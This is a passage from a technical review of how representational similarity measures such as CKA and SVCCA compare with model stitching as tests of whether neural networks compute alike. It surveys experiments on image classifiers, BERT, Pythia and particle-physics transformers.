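In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks randomly among equally good solutions and measured how well linear regression predicted one network's hidden activations from another's. Prediction accuracy depended mainly on the type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Stitching would behave differently, because Insulla and colleagues' result for linear final layers implies that any two optimal solutions to the same task stitch with no penalty, whatever their CKA.

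Some solutions do have a fixed geometry. Braun and colleagues single out those that keep the hidden activations and output weights as small as possible. In all of them, the training data alone determine the table of dot products, so any two have a CKA of 1. The same is true of the solutions with the smallest weights overall, though their table is generally a different one. To see what might push a network towards such solutions, they calculated the effect of several pressures:

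- Performance on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so it places no constraint on how the network divides the work between its layers.
- Robustness to noise in the inputs also depends only on the product.
- Robustness to noise in the weights depends on the layers separately. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, where the columns of $X$ are here the inputs. Only the solutions with small activations and output weights minimise it.

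So similar geometry between two networks may be a sign that training pushed both to be robust or economical as well as to solve the task. Training methods that favour small weights are common, which could be why CKA tracks function as often as it does. Braun and colleagues suggest something similar but do not analyse any particular training method.

They tested part of the theory in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They again reshaped the hidden activations, this time into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class on the training set. Other changes, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections, left the function exactly as it was. These neurons are an example, in a working network, of the useless coordinates that Bansal and colleagues describe. When they added noise to the weights, accuracy generally fell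 faster in the altered networks than in the originals, as the linear theory suggests.

Even a preference for small weights may not determine the geometry of a nonlinear network, according to Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away from it. Where the first preferred direction points is arbitrary, because turning all four by the same angle $\varphi$ gives an equally good code, from which a linear readout can still recover the encoded direction perfectly.

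The turn still changes the similarities between inputs. For two inputs 90 degrees apart, the dot product of the activations is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which varies from 0 to one half. On four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, CKA between the code with $\varphi = 0$ and the code with $\varphi = 45$ degrees is $2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.82. Each neuron starts to respond at a different angle in the two codes, so no linear map turns one code into the other over the whole circle. Direct matching would therefore leave an error, even though a receiver with a linear readout could use either code perfectly after task loss matching.

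Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version. If the inputs have a symmetry that the task and the loss respect, transforming a representation by that symmetry and adjusting its readout to match leaves performance unchanged. The transformation preserves the dot products only if it rotates or reflects the activations, which nothing guarantees in most networks. The equivalence no longer holds if the task breaks the symmetry, as it would if upright images had a special meaning.

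They then trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. CKA between networks fell steeply as the difference in their angles grew (correlation −0.91), while reconstruction error was unrelated to the angle. In their simpler simulations on circular data, neither weight decay, which favours small weights, nor a penalty on total activity made training settle on one angle.

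The effect shrinks with more neurons. With broad responses like those in the four-neuron example, the normalised dot product can vary over a range of $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$ for $n$ neurons, when $n$ is a multiple of four. This range is 0.5 for 4 neurons and about 0.025 for 16. Narrower responses increase the variation again, and so can training. In some runs with 15 neurons, noisy gradient descent aligned the neurons along four directions, or the activity penalty silenced all but four of them.

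## Comparisons of separately trained networks

Constructed examples prove that the measures can disagree, but they don't show how often this happens in networks that weren't designed to produce disagreement. Bansal and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. Most of their networks were 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18s) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also stitched narrower, wider and much deeper residual networks, a simple five-layer convolutional network, a vision transformer, and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. For convolutional networks, their stitching layer was a 1×1 convolution between two batch normalisation steps, which rescale the activations to make training easier. They placed this layer between residual blocks and trained it on the task.

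They reported CKA for the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which gives five pairs of verdicts:

| Networks compared | Linear CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR and supervised training | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of at most 3 points; works in both directions |
| 5,000 and 25,000 training images | As low as 0 | Layers trained on more images improve a weaker receiver |
| 0.25× and 2× the standard width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wide layers improve a narrow receiver, but not the reverse |
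| 80 and 160 passes through the training data | High | Later layers work in the earlier network and improve it |
| Untrained and trained | High only near the input | Small penalty only near the input |

SimCLR trains a network without labels, by teaching it to match differently altered versions of the same photograph. Bansal and colleagues compared a SimCLR network with a supervised one and, as a baseline, compared two supervised networks that differed only in their random seed. The SimCLR network was less similar to a supervised network by CKA than the two supervised networks were to each other, but the stitching penalties for the two comparisons were in the same range. The measures therefore disagree even after allowing for ordinary variation between training runs. On ImageNet, networks trained with SimCLR and two other label-free methods also stitched well into a supervised ResNet-50 at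 every layer, but Bansal and colleagues gave no CKA values for those networks.

The comparison of training-set sizes is less direct because CKA and stitching weren't applied to exactly the same pair of networks. The CKA values compare the 5,000-image network with the 25,000-image one, whereas the stitching experiment used a receiver trained on 10,000 images. The better layers would probably help the 5,000-image network too. In the stitching experiment, layers near the input performed about equally well whichever network they came from, and a shortage of images hurt the middle layers most.

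CKA is symmetric, so it cannot show that one network's layers are better than another's. This is the main difference between CKA and stitching in the width comparison, since CKA scores of 0.7 to 0.9 are not especially low. The two measures broadly agree on training time and on the untrained network.

Bansal and colleagues also state that CKA between networks with different seeds "can be 0". They support this partly by citing Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith's *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which found differences between seeds in one group of layers in very wide or deep networks. The statement should not be generalized to all networks. In Bansal and colleagues' own ResNet-18s, the seed affected CKA less than the training method did.

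A low stitching penalty can also overstate how alike two networks are. Bansal and colleagues suggested studying adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them and so become more robust. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) stitched such networks to ordinary ones, then repeated the test with the stitching layer trained on synthetic images. They made each image by adjusting random noise until the source's activations nearly matched those for a real photograph. If the receiver's original network responds differently to the synthetic image and the photograph, a stitching layer trained to imitate it on the synthetic images will do poorly on photographs. Agreement between robust and ordinary networks was much lower than standard stitching had suggested. Some of the differences that stitching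 does not detect are therefore in what the networks respond to, and not just useless extra activity.

### A test on 12,459 pairs of layers

Almudévar and Ortega ran a much larger comparison, using 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six datasets. They stitched every selected layer of one network to every selected layer of another trained on the same dataset. They paired fully connected networks only with each other and convolutional networks only with each other, which gave 12,459 comparisons. They measured representational similarity mainly by explained variance, again taking the lower of the values for the two directions. They counted a stitch as good if its relative accuracy exceeded 0.95.

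Stitching often worked well even between layers that explained little of each other's variance. The results also depended on the task. CIFAR-100 has 100 image classes, which form 20 broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega kept the networks trained on the 100 classes, fitted a new final layer for the 20 groups, and stitched again. Relative accuracy rose for nearly every pair, although the activations, and therefore any similarity score between them, were unchanged.

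Many stitches worked much better in one direction than in the other, although the most common difference in relative accuracy between directions was close to zero. Such asymmetry is unavoidable in theory because layers discard information. It can appear often in this design, which joins early layers to late ones as well as layers at similar depths.

The sizes of the grid imply that each architecture appears once per dataset and that each network is also paired with itself. About 24% of the comparisons are therefore between layers of a single network. None is between two networks that differ only in their seed, so the experiment lacks the baseline that makes the SimCLR result so clear.

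The study is also weaker evidence about CKA than its size suggests, because Almudévar and Ortega checked CKA against explained variance only on fully connected networks, which supply 2,205 of the comparisons. When the map was restricted to rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, explained variance tracked CKA closely ($R^2 = 0.937$, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). It tracked SVCCA less well ($R^2 = 0.650$), which they attribute to SVCCA dropping low-variance directions. The finding about good stitches at low similarity therefore probably applies to CKA in fully connected networks, but there is no such check for the convolutional networks, which supply the other 82% of the comparisons. All the models were supervised image classifiers, and none was a transformer.

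### A few dominant inputs

Two networks can have a low CKA without differing on most inputs. Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers within a network and found that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers that all resemble one another, a pattern they called block structure. In each of these layers, one principal component held most of the variance, and this component was carried from one layer to the next. Removing it eliminated most of the block structure.

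*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the component to a small number of inputs that produce very large activations. These inputs tend to share a feature, such as background colour. Removing them from the analysis eliminates the block structure. The dominant inputs can change between training runs, which explains why the same layers look so different across seeds.

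A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two networks represent 1,000 images identically in ten equally strong, uncorrelated directions, with activations of typical length 1. Each network also has an eleventh direction that responds to a single image, with an activation of 30, and the image is a different one in each network. CKA is then approximately

$$\frac{1000^2/10}{1000^2/10 + 30^4} = \frac{100{,}000}{910{,}000} \approx 0.11$$

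Deleting the two images would bring CKA back to 1. A stitching layer could drop the eleventh direction, and the stitch would be perfect if the receiving network did not use that direction. If the same image dominated in both networks, CKA would be close to 1 even if the other ten directions had nothing in common.

This could plausibly explain some of the values near 0 that Bansal and colleagues mention, at least in large networks. CKA is still low on the full set of images, so the disagreement with stitching remains, but under this explanation the networks differ in their response to a few images rather than throughout. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that produce the largest activations would distinguish the two cases.

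### Too few inputs or neurons

CKA is too high when there are too few inputs, because its chance level rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that leaves out each input's dot product with itself and can take values from −1 to 1. Gröger and colleagues found that their shuffling correction gives nearly the same values as debiased CKA, and shuffling also works for measures that have no debiased formula.

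Too few neurons have the opposite effect. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that the principal patterns of a small sample of neurons drift away from those of the full layer. The weaker patterns are lost first. In activations from a trained ResNet-18, CKA between a layer and a small random sample of the same layer was misleadingly low. Correcting for the number of inputs does not help. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives an approximation for a version of CKA that already has that correction:

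$$\text{measured CKA} \approx \text{true CKA} \times \sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a + \gamma_a - 1} \times \frac{Q_b}{Q_b + \gamma_b - 1}}$$

Here $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two full representations, and $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of neurons sampled from them. If both representations have 50 effective dimensions and the researcher samples 50 neurons from each, the measured CKA is about 0.51 even when the representations match perfectly.

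*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) attributes both errors to comparing items with themselves, which adds spuriously large values to the calculation. The errors have opposite signs because the two networks share inputs but not neurons. Self-comparisons of inputs therefore inflate both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, while self-comparisons of neurons inflate only the denominator. The paper proposes a distance that can be estimated without either bias. It also points out that shuffling cannot correct for a biased selection of inputs or neurons.

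The shortage of neurons mostly affects brain recordings, because a researcher can usually record every neuron of an artificial network. For the CIFAR-10 results, a shortage of inputs is the more realistic concern. An early ResNet-18 layer with 64 channels at each of 32×32 positions has 65,536 neurons when flattened, but the test set has only 10,000 images. For pure noise of that size, the chance level of CKA would be about 0.87. Real activations are much more correlated than noise, so their chance level is lower. Still, this bias could have inflated the high values in early layers, including the apparent similarity to an untrained network. It cannot explain the low values for SimCLR or for different training-set sizes, because it raises CKA.

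### Spatial positions

In convolutional networks, part of the disagreement may arise because stitching and CKA treat spatial positions differently. A 1×1 stitching layer keeps every position in place, whereas researchers compute CKA either on flattened activations or on activations averaged over positions, which ignores location. Almudévar and Ortega left convolutional networks out of their check on CKA because of this mismatch.

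If two layers detect the same features in different places, averaging their activations over positions before computing CKA may give identical values, while a receiver that depends on location fails. Flattening the activations instead can give a low CKA even though the stitch succeeds. This can happen late in a residual network, which averages over positions just before its final layer, so a feature's location may have little effect on the receiver's output. Computing CKA both ways would show how much of a low value is due to location.

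The restriction to 1×1 convolutions seems to matter less. Bansal and colleagues tried kernels as large as 9×9, which can move information between neighbouring positions. The error of the network stitched from two ResNet-18s with different seeds hardly changed.

### Language models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, applied both measures to transformer language models. They first compared small models of three and four layers that differed in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which was designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Brown and colleagues joined the models with a trained linear map and measured how well the combined model predicted text.

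At every layer, feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU receiver gave a higher loss than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU models may hold strictly more useful information, a difference in quality that CKA could not have shown. They also stitched each model to itself, where a perfect map exists because the stitching layer only has to leave the activations unchanged. The trained layer came closer to this perfect map for SoLU models than for GeLU models. Stitching between the two models gave a higher loss in both directions than stitching the GeLU model to itself, so difficulty in training the stitching layer cannot explain the whole penalty. That difficulty could still explain some of the asymmetry, since the loss was higher with the GeLU receiver.

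Stitching and CKA agreed in the next experiment by Brown and colleagues. McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but some did much better than others on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. Brown and colleagues compared the ten best with the ten worst, using only ordinary sentences. In roughly the last quarter of the layers, stitching a network from one group to a network from the other lowered accuracy considerably, while stitching within a group barely lowered it. CKA also distinguished the two groups in those layers.

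This is encouraging evidence that similarity scores can detect a difference in behaviour that ordinary accuracy misses. But the agreement is less surprising than it looks, because Brown and colleagues plugged the activations in directly, without a stitching layer. They reasoned that copies fine-tuned from one model should still use their neurons in the same way. A rotation of the late layers' activations could ruin such a stitch, whereas a trained affine map would undo the rotation. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the late layers lack information that the other group needs or merely arrange it differently.

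For Pythia, a family of larger language models, Brown and colleagues used only CKA, in its debiased form, and again found block structure. The middle layers of the model with 2.8 billion parameters had low CKA with those of the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion, whose middle layers resembled one another. The 2.8-billion model's narrower attention heads, the components that move information between words, may be a cause. Its overall performance follows the family's trend. The results on image networks are a good reason to test such an outlier with stitching before concluding that it works differently.

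### Networks that receive different inputs

In *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022) trained one set of networks on ordinary images and another on persistence images. A persistence image summarises the shapes in a picture by recording the brightness levels at which connected regions and holes appear and vanish. They treated the conversion to persistence images as the first layer of the second set of networks, so that both sets started from the same pictures. The tasks were to tell apart the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, and to distinguish three kinds of texture.

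CKA between persistence-image networks and ordinary networks was generally well below CKA between networks of the same type. Stitching across types usually lowered accuracy too, but by much less than one would expect from the difference in CKA. In the middle layers of the convolutional networks for digits, a persistence-image source worked as well in an ordinary receiver as in a persistence-image receiver. For one layer of the texture networks, it worked better in the ordinary receiver.

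The measures differ here mainly in how large a difference they show. The ordinary networks were also more accurate before stitching, particularly on textures, so a source could do well when joined to a receiver of another type simply because that receiver was better. The study used three classes per task and only three or four pairs of networks per condition, which is too few to establish how general the pattern is.

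Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, report the opposite disagreement, a high similarity score with a poor stitch, in transformers for particle physics. Their networks classify jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by whether a top quark produced them. One network receives every particle in the jet. The other has the same architecture but receives only the successive splittings along the jet's main branch, which leaves out most of the radiation. At a threshold that keeps half of the true top jets, background rejection, the number of ordinary jets for each one wrongly accepted, was 291 for the full-input network and 136 for the restricted one.

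Rai and Ganguly stitched the restricted network, as the source, to the full-input network, as the receiver, with a trained linear map. From the first to the fifth layer, CKA between the two networks rose from 0.76 to 0.93 and SVCCA rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Rejection after stitching rose only from 128 to 136, less than half of the receiver's rejection of 291 without stitching.

Stitching itself lowers performance here because it compresses the whole jet into a single vector. When Rai and Ganguly passed the full-input network's own activations through the same bottleneck, rejection was about 84 at the first layer and 269 at the fifth. Compared with these baselines, the restricted source network does better at the first layer, where CKA is lowest, but only half as well at the fifth, where CKA is high.

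The choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of similarity score. At every layer, the stitched network kept 99% of the receiver's AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random top jet above a random ordinary one. The deficit involves about one ordinary jet in 200, too few to affect AUC or CKA much. In SVCCA, one or two principal components covered nearly all the variance, so SVCCA and CKA mostly describe the few directions that dominate these layers.

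When Rai and Ganguly gave the restricted network the full set of splittings, rejection after stitching at the fifth layer rose from 136 to 242, while CKA rose only from 0.93 to 0.96.

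## Interventions that change a score or a function while holding the other fixed

Separately trained networks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows which difference lowered a similarity score or made stitching work less well. A controlled intervention makes the cause easier to identify. The researcher alters one network, or the map between two networks, and checks whether the similarity score and performance change together.

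### Scores while a stitching layer trains

Csiszárik and colleagues tracked four scores during the training of a stitching layer. They took pairs of 10-layer convolutional networks, called Tiny-10, that had learned CIFAR-10 from different starting points, and joined each pair at the third layer. The stitching layer began at the least-squares solution, which is the result of direct matching, and then trained on the task. Throughout training they compared its output with the receiver's own activations. Averaged over ten runs, the stitched network's loss fell, and the scores behaved as follows:

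- The share of the receiver's variance that the output explained went down, as it must from a least-squares start.
- CKA also went down on average and varied widely between runs. Nothing in its formula forces this.
- CCA, which ignores invertible linear maps, could not register the training at all.
- SVCCA made large jumps, since a change in the map can change which directions survive its variance cut-off. On average it had no relation to performance.

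The experiment tracked $\text{CKA}(XM, Y)$, where $X$ holds the source's activations, $Y$ holds the receiver's, and $M$ is the stitching map, so $XM$ is the stitching layer's output. The comparisons of separately trained networks in the previous section mostly used $\text{CKA}(X, Y)$. Both networks are frozen, so $\text{CKA}(X, Y)$ stays constant as $M$ changes, and the falling curve is no evidence about how well $\text{CKA}(X, Y)$ predicts stitching. The curve does show that a receiver can perform better on activations less similar to its own.

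Moving away from the least-squares solution can greatly improve accuracy. Between ResNet-20s with different initialisations, direct matching severely reduced accuracy at several layers. Task loss matching recovered nearly all of it, and its lowest relative accuracy was 80%, after the first convolutional layer.

### Lowering CKA on purpose

In a second experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues tried to lower CKA without reducing the network's accuracy. They stitched a ResNet of three times the standard width to itself, with a stitching layer that at first left the activations unchanged. The stitched network therefore started out identical to the original, with a CKA of 1. They then trained the stitching layer on the task with an added penalty equal to CKA. After two passes through the training data, CKA had dropped below 0.7 and accuracy was essentially unchanged.

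The baselines from the first section, for ordinary stitches between networks with different initialisations, were 0.922 ± 0.098 for ResNets and 0.883 ± 0.050 for Tiny-10. A CKA below 0.7 is thus more than two standard deviations below the ResNet average. The baselines also indicate that training on the task alone doesn't usually push CKA this low, and reaching such values took an added penalty.

The source and receiver are the same network here, so $\text{CKA}(X, Y)$ is exactly 1, which agrees with the perfect stitch. CKA and stitching disagree only if we count the stitching layer as part of the source. The stitching layer's output then has a CKA below 0.7 with the receiver's layer, even though the receiver can use that output with no further map.

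A small calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and the receiver ignores one of them. If the stitching layer triples the ignored direction, its variance rises from 1 to 9, and CKA between the old and new activations is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 9}{\sqrt{10}\ \sqrt{9 \times 1 + 9^2}} = \frac{18}{30} = 0.6$$

The receiver's output does not change, and CCA stays at 1. Csiszárik and colleagues did not analyse which directions their stitching layer altered, so this is only one possible explanation.

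Duplicating neurons can also lower CKA without changing a network's function, even when the later layers use every duplicate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication can make the linear CKA between two networks tend to zero while both compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has a layer of ten uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. In one copy of the network, neuron 1 is replaced with a hundred duplicates, and their outgoing weights are divided by a hundred. In a second copy, the same is done to neuron 2. Both copies still compute the original function, but the CKA between their layers is about 0.02. An affine stitching layer could convert either layer into the other exactly.

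### Stitching through a few directions

Csiszárik and colleagues also limited the rank of the stitching layer's matrix to 4, 8 or 16, so that it could pass on only that many combinations of channels at each position. Tiny-10's layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels, so even rank 16 is a restriction in most of them. They fitted one set of these maps by least squares and trained another on the task.

The least-squares maps reproduce more of the receiver's variance than any other map of the same rank, at least on the data used to fit them. Despite this closer geometric match, they gave lower accuracy than the maps of equal rank that were trained on the task.

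The two-neuron example from the theory section has the same property in an extreme form. Suppose the source and receiver both contain the signal, with variance 1, and the same nuisance feature, with variance 100. A rank-1 least-squares map keeps the nuisance feature, so it explains 99% of the variance but leaves accuracy at chance. A rank-1 map trained on the task keeps the signal and reaches 100% accuracy while explaining only 1% of the variance.

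Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the size of a principal component does not directly indicate how much useful information it carries, so scores that rely on principal components, such as SVCCA, may miss something important. Activation size did matter in another of their experiments on Tiny-10, where giving more weight to errors on large activations in direct matching significantly improved accuracy over ordinary least squares. Weighting errors by how strongly the receiver's output responded to each activation brought no consistent gain.

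### Moving some of the inputs

The experiments so far alter a layer in the same way for every input. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when only some inputs move. They took a set of centred activations, left a subset $S$ in place and shifted all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

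$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}} \cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is their mean activation vector, $\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. $D$ is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The direction of the shift does not appear in the formula.

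If only a single outlier moves, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the outlier gets farther away, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. This assumes 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the centre. To bring CKA down to 0.1, the outlier would need to sit about a hundred times as far out as a typical input. Davari and colleagues likewise found that a single point in a real network had to move relatively far to bring CKA down.

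A larger group of points can be moved a much shorter distance to lower CKA. In an artificial test with 10,000 points drawn from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, moving one cube away from the other quickly lowered CKA below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel fell in the same way, unless the kernel was so narrow that it captured only very local relationships.

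Davari and colleagues then repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier could classify about 91% of the activations correctly. They moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activations quickly dropped to about 0, but a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both.

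They did not stitch any networks, but the consequence for stitching is fairly clear. A receiver cannot respond to the shift if its weights are orthogonal to the shift's direction. If they are not, a stitching layer can remove that direction, but this also removes anything else the receiver needed from it. The last-layer test is close to a stitching experiment in that one classifier handles both versions without any map.

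Davari and colleagues also multiplied artificial activations by random invertible matrices and found that CKA could fall to about 0. An affine stitching layer would undo this change exactly by learning the inverse matrix. Whether this counts against CKA depends on the argument about invariance from the first section.

### Setting CKA to chosen values

Davari and colleagues next trained whole networks to produce the CKA values they wanted, rather than altering activations by hand. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in a trained network, then trained the network further to imitate its original outputs while bringing the CKA values close to a target. Whenever accuracy on held-out data fell too far, the procedure automatically gave the CKA objective less weight.

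| Network (CIFAR-10) | Target for CKA between its layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | High between first and last layer | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| | High between all layers | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| | Low between all layers | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| | Five pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot | 85.9% | 85.3% to 85.7% |
| Vision transformer | High between first and last block | 88.7% | 88.3% |
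| | High between all blocks | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| | Low between all blocks | 88.7% | 85.2% |

When plotted as a heat map, the network's CKA values formed a recognisable drawing, while its accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The networks with high or low CKA targets also kept their performance on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. The original convolutional network averaged 66.0% accuracy on these images, and the altered versions averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

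Some targets reduced performance more than this. Lowering CKA between all blocks of the vision transformer reduced performance by 3.5 points, and lowering one of the Gaussian-kernel versions of CKA in the convolutional network reduced it by 4.2. Low similarity between all layers may be hard to combine with good performance in some networks, or the optimisation may not have found the best solution.

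Davari and colleagues also applied the method to block structure, the runs of similar layers in wide networks. They trained ResNet-34s of two, four and five times the standard width to reproduce the CKA values of a standard-width network. This removed the block structure but changed accuracy little, so these networks evidently don't need block structure to perform well. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the standard width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

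Optimising against a score shows what is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary training, which never rewards a network for making its CKA values form a chosen picture, such as a carrot. Davari and colleagues largely accept this limitation. They write that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA or on work that uses it, and that many applications may never encounter the harmful transformations. They urge particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a network was trained, as with many models available for download.

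However, the mechanism makes this reply less reassuring. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network that they had trained towards high CKA between all layers. A group of inputs from a single class had moved far away from the rest, although the training objective did not specify this. Outlying inputs also cause block structure, which arises in ordinary training, so the manipulation apparently relied on an effect that can occur without it.

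The same network may also show the opposite kind of disagreement. The first and last layers of a network normally compute very different things, so high CKA between them probably reflects the displaced inputs rather than shared features. Stitching the two layers would test this, but Davari and colleagues measured only the whole network's accuracy.

### Deleting small principal components

A researcher can keep the score high while function is lost by removing something that barely affects the score. Ding and colleagues did this in the last layer of BERT base, a pre-trained language model with 768 neurons per layer. They deleted principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the reduced layer with the intact one, then trained a linear classifier on the reduced layer to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

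The table gives the point at which each measure reached the threshold for a detectable change, which is the difference between two BERT models with different random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted | Components left | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact layer) | none | 768 | 80% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 350 | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

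Chance accuracy is 50%, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA changed detectably. This is because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, as the theory section explains. PWCCA reached its threshold first, even though changing the seed alone changes it a lot. The surviving directions correlate perfectly with the originals, so PWCCA can detect deletions only if the deleted directions count as correlations of zero.

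None of the three measures reliably detects a loss of accuracy. Even with PWCCA, accuracy fell by five points before the change could be distinguished from the difference between seeds. CKA is also least able to detect deletions that start with the smallest components. Klabunde and colleagues describe a study that instead deleted neurons from the fully connected layers of ImageNet classifiers. There, CKA and the Procrustes distance tracked the change in function better than CCA measures did. A deleted neuron usually contributes to both large and small components, so CKA is more likely to detect its loss.

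A further objection is that probing accuracy and stitching accuracy measure different things. A probe is a new linear classifier, whereas a receiver is a fixed network that may use information a linear classifier can't extract, or may need more information than the probe's task requires. For most layers, this difference seriously limits what Ding and colleagues' experiment can show about stitching.

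The gap between probing and stitching mostly closes at the last layer. If the receiver is a linear classifier trained on the intact layer, the best affine stitch is as good as the best probe, because the stitching layer can compensate for the receiver's weights, as the theory section explained. The experiment can therefore be read as showing a stitching penalty of about 17 points at a CKA no lower than that between two random seeds. Probing results for the middle layers of BERT can't be translated into stitching penalties in this way.

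The difference between probing and stitching matters more near the input. Davari and colleagues compared three networks: one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise the same images with random labels, and one left untrained. In the first two layers, CKA between the first network and each of the others was relatively high, whether or not they shared a random seed, but linear probes on those layers differed in accuracy and the filters looked very different. Davari and colleagues conclude that high CKA doesn't mean the features are equally useful.

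But Bansal and colleagues found only a small stitching penalty near the input when an untrained network supplied the activations. Early layers that differ under a probe may therefore still be interchangeable if the receiving network has enough layers left to process them. The two studies used different networks, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is correct, CKA and stitching agree about early layers, and probing disagrees with both.

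### Forgetting an earlier task

Deleting components damages a network artificially, but networks also lose abilities through ordinary training. When a network learns one task after another without revisiting old examples, its accuracy on earlier tasks often drops sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare a network before and after forgetting.

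They trained networks on two series of five tasks, one task after another. In the first series, each task rotated handwritten digits by a further 22.5 degrees. In the second, each task contained five new classes from CIFAR-100. As a control, they started from the same network after the first task and kept the old examples in the training data as they added each new task. This jointly trained network performed well on all five tasks, whereas the sequentially trained one did much worse on the earlier ones. The table gives CKA between each layer after the first task and the same layer after the fifth.

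| Layer | Sequential training (forgets) | Joint training (remembers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, layer 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rotated digits, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, block 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, block 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, block 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, block 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

CKA was slightly lower for the network that forgot, so it ranked the two correctly. (One of their figure captions reverses the comparison, but the values and the main text agree.) But the margins are tiny, and someone who saw only the left-hand column would have no reason to suspect that performance had collapsed. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that CKA changes little when training on each task is short. They used five passes through the data per task and deliberately chose settings that made forgetting worse, so the case is less natural than it first appears.

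These hidden layers could also be as similar as their high CKA indicates. Accuracy on an old task depends on the whole network, including the output layer. If training on new tasks mainly changes the output layer, the hidden layers may still contain everything the old task needs. This is plausible for the rotated digits, where all tasks share one output layer.

It is less likely for CIFAR-100. In their main comparison of training methods, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave each CIFAR-100 task its own output layer. If they did the same here, later training would not have directly altered the first task's output layer, so the damage must come from the activations that reach it. The network after five tasks would then be like a stitched network without the stitching layer, with new hidden layers feeding an old output layer at a CKA of about 0.93. A modest rearrangement of the activations could therefore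 cause the failure, and a trained affine map might repair it.

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, investigated where forgetting occurs in networks that label every pixel of a photograph. Each network first learned 15 kinds of object and then five more. During the second stage, the training labels marked the old objects as background. Kalb and Beyerer fed the updated network's activations into the later layers of the old one, without a stitching layer. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, relative to the old network's original score on the first 15 classes.

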